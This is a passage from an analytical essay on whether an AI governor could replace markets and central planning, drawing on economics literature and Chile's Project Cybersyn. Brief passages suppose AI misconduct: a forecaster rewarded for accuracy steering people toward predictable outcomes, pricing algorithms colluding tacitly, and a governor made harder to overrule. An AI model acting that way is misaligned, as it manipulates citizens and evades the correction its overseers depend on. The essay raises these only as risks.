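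Trying out a web page costs almost nothing. Trying out a physical product costs far more, although a government could probably afford it. Suppose an AI governor has 10,000 ideas for new products, of which one in twenty is worth making. It tests each idea in a small trial costing $200,000, then tests those that pass in a larger trial costing $5 million. At each stage, 80 percent of the good ideas tested pass, as do 10 percent of the bad ones.

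| | If 1 idea in 20 is good | If 1 idea in 5 is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas at the start | 500 | 2,000 |
| Ideas that pass the small trial | 1,350 | 2,400 |
| Good ideas that pass both trials | 320 | 1,280 |
| Bad ideas that pass both trials | 95 | 80 |
| Total cost | $8.75 billion | $14 billion |
| Cost per good product | $27 million | $11 million |

Even the larger sum is less than 0.05 percent of American national output. A governor with better judgment (right-hand column) would pay less than half as much for each success. But if each trial lasts six months, both governors would wait a year for their results, and longer to learn whether people kept using the products.

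A trial also has to make people give something up. Nearly everyone accepts a free tape player, so the governor would learn little about its value unless people paid for it with money they could have spent on something else. The governor would therefore have to keep a market for consumer goods, as Lange intended to.

Money matters less here than having only one judge. Suppose a good but strange idea has a 10 percent chance of appealing to any one investor. If its inventor can ask ten investors who think independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

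1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

A sole planner would have to recognize the idea 65 percent of the time to do as well as the ten investors. Ten copies of the same AI would not count as ten investors, because they would tend to miss the same things. The governor could spend part of its budget on ideas it considered bad, or let outsiders spend that part. Letting outsiders spend it would restore much of what competition does now, including allowing people to try things the governor thinks are foolish.

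### Information that comes from trading

Pirrong makes another objection that more intelligence would not remove. Sandbu expects AI to learn about preferences and technology by collecting prices from huge numbers of transactions. Pirrong notes that if the AI then takes over the allocation of resources, those transactions stop and the data disappear. The AI could use old prices for a while, but they would become less informative each year. It could keep consumer markets and calculate shadow prices for everything else, but it would then depend on firms' reports of what they could do instead of observing what they were willing to pay.

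Pirrong himself gives an example of how the two can be combined. In much of the United States, a regional operator runs an auction in which power stations offer electricity at various prices and buyers bid for it. A central program then works out which stations should run, in some cases for every five minutes of the day. He says this closely resembles the market socialism of Lange and his ally Abba Lerner. The calculation is fully centralized, but the operator does not have to understand every boiler. If a plant's owner thinks a boiler is about to fail, she can raise her price without explaining why. She loses money if she is wrong, so she has a reason to get it right. A superintelligent operator could improve the program a good deal, but it would still have reason to collect those offers.

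In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling goes further and denies that AI can do economic calculation at all without people. The cost of using steel for a bridge is whatever other use of it people would have valued most. A machine can add up numbers, she argues, but it does not care about one outcome more than another until a person tells it to. Even an AI far cleverer than any person would still have to get its values from the people it serves. But this only shows that the AI has to learn from people. Markets are one way for it to do that, and nobody has shown that they are the only way.

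Daron Acemoglu's main objection, in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, is that putting so much power in one place would be a serious danger even if an AI could do all the data collection and computing that markets do now. His example is the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. Better data on each village could have helped Stalin take more grain.

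## Governing people who respond to the plan

People change their behavior in response to a government's plans, whereas a storm does not change course because someone has forecast it. If a government announces a higher tax on new cars from January, people will rush to buy cars in December, before the tax has raised any money. Even a governor that knew everything people did last year would have to work out how they will respond to its plans, and many of them will try to guess those plans before it announces them.

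### The Lucas critique

Economists usually predict a policy's effect from records of how people behaved. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these records came from people who expected the old policy. When the policy changes, people's expectations change too, and the old patterns may no longer hold.

One of his examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the cost of new machinery. If firms think the credit is permanent, they have no reason to hurry. If they expect it to end next year, they buy early, as shoppers do in a sale. Suppose capital costs firms *r* = 14 percent a year and machines lose *δ* = 15 percent of their value a year. The boost to investment from a temporary credit, divided by the boost from a permanent one of the same size, is then about

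(2 + r − δ) / (r + δ) = 1.99 / 0.29 ≈ 7

Lucas put the ratio at about 4.5 for a more realistic pattern, in which the credit is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. A governor that had carefully measured the effect of a permanent credit could therefore be badly wrong about a temporary one, and more data from the years of the permanent credit would not help. A model can forecast well under one policy and still be useless for choosing a different one.

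Lucas thought economists could learn how people respond to rules that a government announces, explains and keeps to. But he thought no conceivable model could predict how people would respond to a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, so policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will behave must take citizens "into their confidence". A superintelligent governor might predict people's responses better than Lucas expected, because it could study how they form their expectations. It would still have to predict what millions of people think it will do next, which is much easier if its own behavior is easy to predict.

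### How the best decision can make things worse

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a government that knows exactly what its actions will do and whose aims everyone shares. They showed that such a government can still do harm by choosing the best action each time. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, it is best to protect them with levees. People know this, so they build the houses and the government pays for the levees. If the government announces that it will not build levees, nobody believes it, but a law against building houses there would work.

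Kydland and Prescott made the same argument about inflation. To put invented numbers on it, let *u* be unemployment and π inflation, both in percent. The government wants to minimize

loss = u² + π²

Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, so inflation that is higher than they expected makes labor cheaper, and firms hire more people:

u = 6 − (π − expected π)

Whatever inflation people expect, the government does best by setting inflation, π, to (6 + expected π) / 2. People then notice the higher inflation and come to expect it.

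| Expected inflation | Inflation the government chooses | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 55.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 72 |

In the last row, people's expectations are correct, and the government has no reason to choose a different inflation rate. Unemployment is back at 6 percent, and inflation is now also 6 percent. If the government could promise zero inflation and be believed, unemployment would still be 6 percent, but the loss would be only 36.

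More computing power does not close the gap between 72 and 36, because the government has already made the best possible decision in every row. The gap exists because people know the government would break a promise of zero inflation, since 3 percent inflation would cut the loss from 36 to 18. The cause is not a conflict between rich and poor, or between citizens and a greedy ruler. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households.

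Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit for investment. In each round, economists estimated how firms behaved, the government chose the best policy for that behavior, and firms adapted to the new policy. In one case the economy became steadier for two rounds, then deteriorated until it was clearly worse off than if the government had left the credit alone. In another case, the swings grew with every round. Whenever the process settled down, they found a simple rule that worked better, usually by a wide margin. A governor that re-estimated its model every night could go through these rounds only as fast as firms adapted.

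### Could an AI keep its promises?

To prevent such meddling, Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress write rules for taxes and monetary policy that take effect two years after passage. Most delays make governing harder, but this one would help because nobody could change the rules in response to the latest figures.

An AI might be able to commit itself without the delay. It does not have to win elections, and its designers could publish its rule as code, which anyone could run to see what the AI would do if unemployment rose to 8 percent. The designers could also give it different aims from the public's. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than most people do. If the AI in the example minimizes u² + 3π², inflation settles at 2 percent, and the public's loss is 36 + 4 = 40. But such a governor does too little about unemployment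 when a real shock hits.

However, the promise is only as firm as the limits on changing the code. Anyone who can retrain the AI or order it to make an exception has the same temptation as a politician. So does a sovereign that can rewrite its own rules, even if it cares only about its citizens, because breaking the promise would help them at the time. People would also need a way to confirm that the published code was the code in use. This is easiest with a simple rule, but following a simple rule takes little intelligence. Many countries already get some of the benefit by giving an independent central bank an inflation target. An AI could probably commit more firmly than a central bank, but only if it were harder to overrule, which would also make its mistakes harder to correct.

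### Targets, false reports and the ratchet

People also respond to how a government measures them. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a ministry pays schools by their exam results, teachers will drill children for the exam, and the results will be a worse measure of what the children know.

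Soviet planners had this problem on a large scale. A factory director whose monthly output fell 1 percent short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, according to *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010), which draws on court and Communist Party archives. Many directors reported goods that did not exist, often with help from the customers who were supposed to receive them. In 1946 the government ordered a crackdown. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first few months and sentenced four people to death, but the false reporting continued.

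The worst scandal followed Nikita Khrushchev's campaign, launched in December 1958, to match American meat consumption by 1965. The party chief of Riazan province promised enormous increases, and other regions copied him. Officials had huge numbers of livestock slaughtered, reported future deliveries as already made, and counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces. The scandal broke in January 1961, after the promised meat had failed to reach the shops.

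Managers also hid what they were able to produce. Weitzman, in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, describes how planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance. Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes in a good year and 105 in a bad one, its target is 100, and its manager gets a bonus of 30 percent of salary for each year the factory meets its target. A manager who makes 101 tonnes every year earns three years' salary in bonuses over a decade. A manager who makes 120 tonnes in the first year gets a target of 120 from then on and misses it in every bad year. If half the years are bad, showing the factory's true capacity costs the manager a year and a half's salary. The country therefore gets 101 tonnes a year instead of an average of 112.5.

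*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which people held back substantially when there was no competition in the labor market, but the effect nearly disappeared when there was. With competition, a worker whose employer keeps raising the target can go elsewhere. Workers would not have that option if a central planner were the only employer.

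### What it costs to make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the study of rules that give people a reason to use their private information honestly. The designer chooses payments that make telling the truth people's best option. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field, and Roger Myerson developed much of its mathematics.

Suppose a tonne of steel is worth 12 to a planner. Making *y* tonnes costs an efficient mill y²/2 and an inefficient mill y². Half the mills are efficient, but only a mill's manager knows which kind it is. If the planner knew too, it would order 12 tonnes from each efficient mill and 6 from each inefficient one, and pay each mill its exact costs. If it has to ask the managers, the efficient mills will claim to be inefficient, because they will then receive 36 for 6 tonnes that cost them 18 to make.

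| | Efficient mill makes | Inefficient mill makes | Planner's average gain per mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner knows every mill's costs | 12 | 6 | 54 |
| Planner believes what mills report | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Planner offers the best possible choice of contracts | 12 | 4 | 48 |

The planner does best by offering each mill a choice between 80 for 12 tonnes and 16 for 4 tonnes. An efficient mill makes a profit of 8 either way, so a tiny extra payment would make it choose the larger order. An inefficient mill would lose 64 on the larger order, so it takes the smaller one. On average, the planner gains 6 less per mill than with full knowledge. Of that, 4 goes to the efficient mills as profit, and 2 is lost because the planner orders less steel from the inefficient mills to make lying less attractive. A faster computer could find these contracts sooner, but no contracts can raise the average gain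 per mill above 48.

A planner must pay more for honest information if it can't commit to future terms. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyzed a planner that changes its terms once it has seen what a firm can do. In the steel example, a mill that chooses the 12-tonne contract reveals that it is efficient, so next year the planner will pay only its costs. If the mill instead passes for an inefficient one, it makes a profit of 8 this year and 18 next year. The planner must therefore offer a profit of 26 to get an efficient mill to reveal itself in the first year. If the planner could promise to keep the same contracts for both years, a total of 16 would be enough. Freixas and colleagues expected similar effects in taxation and inside firms.

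Markets also miss some gains from trade when people keep information to themselves. In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to themselves. They proved that, in general, no voluntary rules can bring about every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In their best-known example, even the best rules lose about 16 percent of the possible gains.

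### Fernández-Villaverde's argument for markets

In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued that machine learning cannot replace markets because data are scarce, behavior changes with policy, and people have reasons to hide what they know. He uses machine learning in his own research and favors it for narrower jobs, such as spotting early signs of a financial crisis.

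By his rule of thumb, a complex neural network needs about 10 million labeled examples. The United States had only 292 quarters of reliable figures for national output from 1947 to 2019, and the older ones become less informative as the economy changes. This shortage of data is a stronger objection to a network trained from scratch for one task than to today's general models, which draw on knowledge from many other fields. He also thought the Lucas critique applied to nearly all machine learning, because machine learning finds statistical patterns without explaining them. That objection is also weaker against an AI that can build and test economic theories. Researchers have trained AI systems to set taxes for simulated workers who learn to respond, although real workers may respond differently.

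Fernández-Villaverde thought incentives were a more serious problem than either of these. Each year his department at the University of Pennsylvania assigns courses to about 32 teachers, and finding the best timetable takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But a professor willing to teach a large new course has no reason to say so, since it means more work for the same pay. If the department let teachers name a price for each course, the professor would ask for more than he needed whenever he thought his colleagues disliked the course. He might even pretend to dislike large classes from his first day on the job.

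He concluded that markets are the only reliable way anyone has found to get this kind of information from people. But markets have limits even in his own example, where he concedes that the department has too few teachers for a proper market and that its staff and students end up unhappy. He allows that some set of rules might get teachers to answer honestly, but expects it to be too complex for larger problems. A superintelligent designer might be able to handle that complexity, but it would still have to reward people for telling the truth, as in the steel example.

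### Watching instead of asking

A governor could also try to observe what people won't tell it. This would work well against frauds like the one in Riazan, because an AI with access to every delivery record would quickly notice the same meat arriving twice. An AI inspector would also have no career interest in hiding fraud. Soviet monitoring failed partly because senior officials shared the credit for success on paper, while people who reported fraud often suffered for it.

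But cameras can't record what people could have done. A factory that makes 101 tonnes when it could make 120 leaves no false records. The AI could estimate the factory's capacity from its machinery and from the output of similar factories, which would make hiding capacity less profitable. The manager might then choose not to buy a better machine. That would be worse for the country than a half-idle machine, because the extra capacity would not exist even in an emergency. Close surveillance also reduces people's privacy, and they might accept lower output to keep it.

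### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

Even a forecast can change what people do. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can be self-consistent, meaning that it comes true after everyone has reacted to it.

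Suppose the governor forecasts what percentage of drivers will take a certain bridge, and drivers avoid it if they expect it to be busy:

actual share = 80 − 0.6 × forecast share

If the governor forecasts that 80 percent of people will take the bridge, only 32 percent do. If it forecasts 50 percent, 50 percent do. At least one forecast will always come true like this if people's reactions change smoothly as the forecast changes. On a graph of the actual share against the forecast, an unbroken line covering every forecast from 0 to 100 percent must at some point meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

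Whole economies may be harder to forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, is more optimistic and proves that a program can efficiently learn forecasts that are right on average, even if a small change in the forecast causes a large change in how people react. The program may have to randomize its forecasts, and its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of results it has seen. A health service that makes thousands of predictions about patients could learn this way, but a central bank that publishes four forecasts a year would have only 40 results after a decade.

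A self-consistent forecast can also be a bad one. In the inflation example, people expect 6 percent and get 6 percent. Perdomo constructs an extreme case, which one can picture as a shaky bank whose depositors believe the governor. Whatever chance of failure the governor announces, the true chance is within one percentage point of it. If the governor announces about 50 percent, it is right on average, but nobody can tell from the forecast whether the bank will survive. The bank fails 1 percent of the time if the governor announces 0 percent, and 99 percent of the time if it announces 100 percent. These two forecasts are equally accurate, so a governor that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. A governor rewarded for good forecasts could either learn what people will do or steer them toward something easier to predict, a distinction that Hardt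 and Mendler-Dünner make.

### When citizens and firms have AI too

A governor would probably not be the only one with a powerful AI. Kydland and Prescott assumed that private citizens, or the experts they hire, know as much about the economy as the government does. This was a bold assumption about households in 1977, but it becomes more realistic once anyone can ask an AI what the central bank will do next. In the inflation table, the government gains for a while because people take time to adjust their expectations. People with good AI advisers might expect 6 percent inflation from the start, in which case the government would gain nothing.

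The governor's speed advantage would also shrink if people used AIs of their own. A governor that thinks a million times faster than people can easily outthink a human tax lawyer. But if the lawyer has an AI that thinks half a million times faster than people, the governor is only twice as fast, and the lawyer needs to find only one loophole that the governor has failed to close.

The economy would also become harder to model. When firms replace their AI systems every few months, records of how they responded to last year's tax describe systems they no longer use. To simulate the new ones exactly, the governor would need about as much computing power as the firms do. If the governor had a tenth of the country's chips and private users had the rest, it would have to rely on approximations. Private AI systems may also behave in ways their owners never planned. Fernández-Villaverde notes that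 companies running similar pricing algorithms could end up colluding without any agreement, because their price experiments become correlated.

Some parts of governing would become easier. Household AIs might respond to a tax cut within days, which would shorten one of the longest delays in economic policy. A mill manager's AI could work out that a contract rewards honesty, even if the contract is too complicated for the manager to follow. If most people relied on the same few models, the governor could predict people's behavior more easily by running those models itself. But millions of people would then make the same mistake at the same time, much as trading programs did in the flash crash of May 2010.

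## Governing without detailed prediction: buffers, experiments, prices and local control

A governor that can't predict how people will respond could choose policies that depend less on prediction. A very capable one might keep reserves, test its ideas in a few places and leave most decisions to people who know more about them. This is a good reply to most objections to government by AI, but it makes it less clear why the governor would need so much power.

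### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he showed how few responses can limit a controller. Suppose a ministry faces 1,000 kinds of disturbance and has 10 possible responses, and no response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. At most 10 disturbances can then end in any one outcome, one for each response, so

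kinds of outcome ≥ 1,000 / 10 = 100

If only one outcome is acceptable, the ministry will fail to reach it for at least 990 of the disturbances. It can find more responses or delegate. If 100 local offices each handle 10 of the disturbances and have 10 responses of their own, Ashby's law allows every office to succeed.

The condition about outcomes matters because one response can work for several disturbances. A cash payment helps a family whose house has flooded and also a family whose main earner has lost a job. If each response works equally well for 20 disturbances, the minimum falls from 100 outcomes to 5. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore rejects the popular version of the law, that a controller always needs as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium, for example, finds food and avoids poison with two actions, increasing or decreasing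 its random movement. Dewhurst's *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991) calls the law "a limited tautology", and Ashby said that it owed nothing to experiment, so a government still has to find out which of its problems share a remedy.

Ashby also saw the law as a limit on communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions whose movements generate 10 million bits of information a day, but his signallers can send him only 576,000. Ashby reckoned that even Hitler's power to regulate Germany came to just "1 man-power". An AI governor would have much more capacity, since a fast optical link can carry 10 million bits in a fraction of a millisecond. It could write a separate tax bill for every household. But it would still have only one interest rate to set, even if the shipyards needed a lower one and the housing market a higher one.

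### Reserves and spare capacity

A reserve is useful because nobody has to predict what will go wrong. Even perfect control with an 18-month delay leaves a typical error 4.2 times the size of a typical monthly shock. If the errors follow a bell curve, a reserve twice as large as the typical error would cover the shortfall about 98 percent of the time.

Spare capacity works in a similar way. Suppose patients arrive at a hospital's only scanner at random, and scans vary randomly in length around an average of 30 minutes. The average wait is

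wait = scan time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

Patients wait 2 hours on average when the scanner is busy 80 percent of the time, and 9½ hours when it is busy 95 percent of the time. A governor could shorten the wait by scheduling routine scans better, but it could not schedule emergencies.

Spare capacity costs money every year and looks wasteful until someone needs it. The United States used up most of the N95 masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. Reserves also run out if a problem lasts too long, and people may take more risks if they expect the government to rescue them.

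A center can make reserves cheaper by sharing them. Suppose each of 16 regions needs 100,000 tonnes of grain to be safe from its own bad harvests, or 1.6 million tonnes in all. If the harvests are independent, a shared reserve needs only

100,000 × √16 = 400,000 tonnes

But if one drought hits every region at once, the shared reserve will be far too small.

### Policies that do tolerably in many futures

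Robust decision making is a way to choose a policy without knowing how likely each future is. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them. Suppose a town is choosing a sea wall. The table shows each wall's total cost, which is construction plus later flood damage, in millions of dollars. A wall's regret in a given future is its total cost minus that of the best wall for that future.

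| Wall | Small sea-level rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meter | 10 | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| 2 meters | 30 | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 meters | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

The 2-meter wall has the smallest maximum regret. A town that looked only at the worst possible cost would build a 3-meter wall. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) calls this kind of choice "often too conservative". But choosing the 2-meter wall for its robustness can also cost more on average. If the town knew that a small rise was 80 percent likely and the other two 10 percent each, the 1-meter wall would cost $24 million on average and the 2-meter wall $35 million.

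*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied the same rule to climate policy. It built 100 model structures from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them and ranked each policy by its largest regret. Accounting for disagreement between the models favored faster emissions cuts.

Speed helps a lot here, because analysts have to run many simulations. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists that workload as the method's main drawback, and counts it as a strength that the method needs no probabilities. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes a further crucial step, searching for the conditions in which the chosen policy does worse than its rivals. A fast governor could search millions of combinations of conditions.

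However, it can search only the futures that its models can produce, and the list of futures affects the answer. Suppose someone adds an extreme rise in which the three walls would cost 310, 280 and 210. The largest regrets become 100, 70 and 50, so the 3-meter wall is now the choice with the smallest largest regret. Someone has to decide whether that future is plausible enough to include, which brings back some of the guesswork about probabilities.

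### Trying a policy in a few places first

A government can also find out what works by trying it. Suppose a country has 100 regions, and its government can tell after three years whether a reform works. Count one point for each year that a region spends under a good reform, and subtract one for each year under a bad one. The government can introduce the reform everywhere at once, or in 10 regions first and in the rest only if it works. Over ten years, the average scores are:

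| | Everywhere at once | Ten regions first |
|---|---|---|
| Half of reforms work, and failures end after three years | 350 | 350 |
| A third work, and failures end after three years | 133 | 223 |
| Half work, and the harm from failures is permanent | 0 | 315 |

In the top row, the trial gains nothing on average, because what 90 regions lose by waiting for a good reform cancels out the harm they avoid from a bad one. Trials are worth running when most ideas fail or failures are hard to undo. A governor could therefore run fewer trials if it had excellent judgment and some evidence of it.

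Trials can also mislead. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 policy experiments in China and reported in 2021 that over 80 percent took place in areas richer than average. Local officials also made extra efforts that other areas did not repeat later. An AI could remove the bias toward richer areas by picking regions at random. It would have more trouble with people who behave differently because they know a trial will end, such as firms that rush to use a tax credit before it expires. Effects also cross borders. A region that raises its fuel tax may appear to have cut consumption when drivers are buying fuel in the next region.

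Ending a failed trial can be politically hard, because some people will have come to depend on it. A rule that ends every trial automatically unless someone renews it would help, but it would also end some successful ones.

### Weaker links

Connections let a local failure spread. If each failure causes *R* others on average, and *R* is less than 1, the average total is

total failures = 1 / (1 − R)

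At *R* = 0.9, one failure leads to ten in all. Weakening the links until *R* is 0.5 cuts the total to two. Fernández Salguero notes that shocks to single industries may not average out across an economy if many other industries depend on the same few suppliers. A governor that could see the whole supply network might find these suppliers and pay for alternatives.

Weak connections between power grids can keep a failure from spreading, but they also limit how much electricity a region can import in an emergency. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Texas, which has its own grid with few connections to the others, was unaffected. In February 2021 extreme cold shut down many Texas power stations, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Because of those weak connections, Texas could import very little electricity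 from its neighbors.

### Taxes instead of quotas

A governor that sets a price can avoid having to know everyone's costs. Suppose it wants two power plants to cut pollution by 100 tonnes in total. Cutting *x* tonnes costs the first plant x²/2 dollars and the second 3x²/2. If the governor doesn't know this and orders each to cut 50 tonnes, the total cost is $5,000. With a tax of $75 a tonne, each plant cuts until the next tonne would cost it more than $75. The first cuts 75 tonnes and the second 25, for a total of $3,750. The governor sets only one price here, whereas Lange wanted a board to set prices for every machine and material.

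It still has to choose the right tax. If cutting costs a third more than it thought, the same tax brings a cut of only 75 tonnes. In 1974 Martin Weitzman worked out when this matters:

advantage of a tax over a quota = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here *c* is how quickly the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as the plants cut more, *b* is how quickly the benefit of one more tonne falls, and σ² measures the uncertainty about costs. A tax is better if *c* is larger than *b*. This usually favors a tax on carbon dioxide, because one year's emissions add little to what is already in the air. A quota is safer for a lake close to the threshold at which its vegetation dies, because a few extra tonnes of fertilizer could do enormous damage. A governor can also fix the total and let the plants trade permits, which guarantees the cut at the lower cost, but the price of permits may then swing widely.

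In every version, somebody has to measure the pollution and decide how much of it to allow.

### Ostrom's overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied places where many authorities had overlapping powers and no single one was in charge. She called this kind of government polycentric. Local groups make and enforce their own rules, and larger bodies handle whatever the local groups can't.

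Ostrom and her colleagues compared more than a hundred irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmer-run systems often delivered water more fairly to fields at the far end than government-run systems with better equipment. Farmers near the source of a simple system need their downstream neighbors' help to repair it every year, so they have a reason to share the water. When a government builds a permanent concrete dam, upstream farmers no longer need that help and lose this reason to share. An engineer who looked only at the dam would miss this effect and expect the system to improve.

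Ostrom's group found that small and medium-sized police departments in American cities generally handled patrols and calls at least as well as large ones. Larger agencies often ran crime laboratories for many small departments, so the best size depended on the task.

Overlapping authorities duplicate work and can take years to reach agreement. A powerful local family may also find it easier to control a village council than a national ministry. Local rules work best when the people who make them bear most of the consequences. This is true of rules for a village canal, but the effects of a village's carbon dioxide emissions fall mostly on people elsewhere.

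### Project Cybersyn

From 1971 to 1973, Chile tried to use computers to combine central and local control. President Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over the major mines and 68 other companies by the end of 1971 and was struggling to manage them. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, CORFO, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) describes how Beer applied Ashby's ideas to an organization with five levels, in which the upper levels deal only with what the lower ones cannot. Allende wanted the system to be decentralized and to involve workers.

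The government gave the project time on one mainframe. According to *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's later book, the team found in a state company's storage 400 unused telex machines, which send typed messages over a network. Engineers visited factories and chose about five key figures to monitor, such as output or the use of raw materials. They worked out a normal range for each figure and how long the factory should have to fix a problem. Factories were to send their figures every day, and a program looked for unusual changes.

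An alert was supposed to go first to the factory's manager. If the manager did not solve the problem in the time allowed, the alert would go to a committee for the whole industry, then to CORFO's management, and finally to senior officials in a central operations room. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom". If the limits were too short, the center would interfere constantly, and if they were too long, shortages could spread to other factories.

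In practice, the staff did not follow this rule. One of the chief engineers recalled sending results straight to CORFO without notifying the factory managers. According to *Project Cybersyn* (Shalizi, 2022), Medina's book describes staff alerting the factory, CORFO's telex room and the project's director at the same time. The director, Espejo, writes in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports arrived a few days late. Shalizi concludes that this delay was too long for problems to be caught early.

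The telex network helped the government survive a strike in October 1972, when 40,000 truck drivers tried to paralyze the economy. The government had about 200 trucks with loyal drivers. Officials in a command center with 20 telex machines handled some 2,000 messages a day about where fuel was short, which roads were open and where the trucks were. Allende ended the strike through a political compromise that brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. Shalizi points out that this effort did not use the alert program and that telegrams would have worked too, but he thinks the network gained the government time and a stronger bargaining position.

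After the strike, CORFO used the network to produce a daily report on the economy with data a few days old. The previous method had taken six months. By May 1973 the system covered, at least in part, 26.7 percent of the nationalized firms, which brought in half of the sector's revenue.

The rest of the project achieved much less. An economic simulator, written with software from Forrester's group, never got past the experimental stage. The operations room had seven chairs and screens showing hand-drawn slides, and the government never used it to run the economy. Beer wanted workers to build the models of their own factories, but engineers mostly dealt with managers. The system also could not do anything about inflation, falling copper prices or the loss of foreign credit. During a second strike in August 1973, it could locate trucks but not prevent attacks on them. The military overthrew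 Allende on September 11 and later dismantled the room.

Cybersyn's telex network cut a six-month delay to a few days, so Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) undersells it by calling the project "a masterful branding effort". But Cybersyn is little evidence of whether a computer can plan an economy, because it didn't plan one. Shalizi compares it to a modern dashboard that warns managers when a figure looks odd. He notes that the software would now run on a phone, so an AI version would have almost no lag. However, it would also make it easier for the center to see every problem at once, and harder for the center to wait while a factory tried to solve one.

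The same tools could also serve very different governments. Repressive regimes in Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems. *The Political Sins of Cybernetics* (Figueroa, 2023), a review of a podcast about the project, presents this as a warning to enthusiasts for digital socialism.

### Local control among machines

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect signal delay to keep some decisions local even among machines. Trading firms already put their computers next to the stock exchange because of this delay. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to avoid obstacles by itself.

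A faster mind would notice these delays more. A signal takes about 45 milliseconds to cross the United States and return through 9,000 km of optical fiber. To an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, that would feel like twelve and a half hours. A local copy could do a lot of thinking in that time. The delay matters for a fault on a power line, which equipment has to isolate within a fraction of a second, but hardly matters for a school budget. In favor of centralizing, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which a single strong AI agent did better than a group of them.

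Experiments with today's AI agents give mixed results on whether central or local control works better. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that teams of language models had a median speedup of 1.36 over a single model when tasks were assigned in advance, but 0.88, a slowdown, when the models divided the work among themselves. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents in a cooperative video game did better when they communicated directly than when they went through a central planner. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) tested arrangements between these extremes and found that the best one depended on the task.

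A system's size is also a reason to control it locally. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) studies how to schedule inspections and repairs. If each of 100 bridges can be in five conditions, the network has 5¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁷⁰. No central program can plan for each state separately. Local programs can handle a network this large, but they coordinate imperfectly and so achieve less than an ideal central plan would.

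However, a governor that delegates to copies of itself distributes only the computing. The copies would probably share its values and blind spots, and citizens would have no more say than before. Delegating to people brings in knowledge and preferences that the governor lacks, but some of those people will make choices it considers wrong.

### What remains for a center

If the best plan leaves most decisions to others, the case for a central planner is much weaker. A governor that sets a pollution tax doesn't need to own the power plants, and one that runs regional trials doesn't need to choose every region's policies. Governments already use all these methods, though often badly. An AI adviser could work out better taxes, reserves and trials for them, and an operator could run some of these.

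Some tasks still need a central authority, or at least an agreement that covers everyone. They include managing a currency, limiting pollution that crosses every border, and stopping an epidemic before it spreads beyond one region. Someone also has to share out reserves, settle disputes between local authorities and make sure that trials measure the same things. Most of these jobs are narrow enough for separate institutions to do.

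The best remaining argument for a powerful governor is that good decentralized arrangements often don't arise on their own. Companies that benefit from a quota may lobby against a tax, and a rich region may refuse to share its reserves. An all-powerful governor could overrule them. But this supports only the power to set up such arrangements, which is much less than the power to run everything afterward.

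Keeping that power could also undermine them. Suppose a town can invest $10 million in a water system that will save it $15 million, but there is a 40 percent chance that the governor will take the system over and keep the savings. The town can then expect to save only

0.6 × 15 = $9 million

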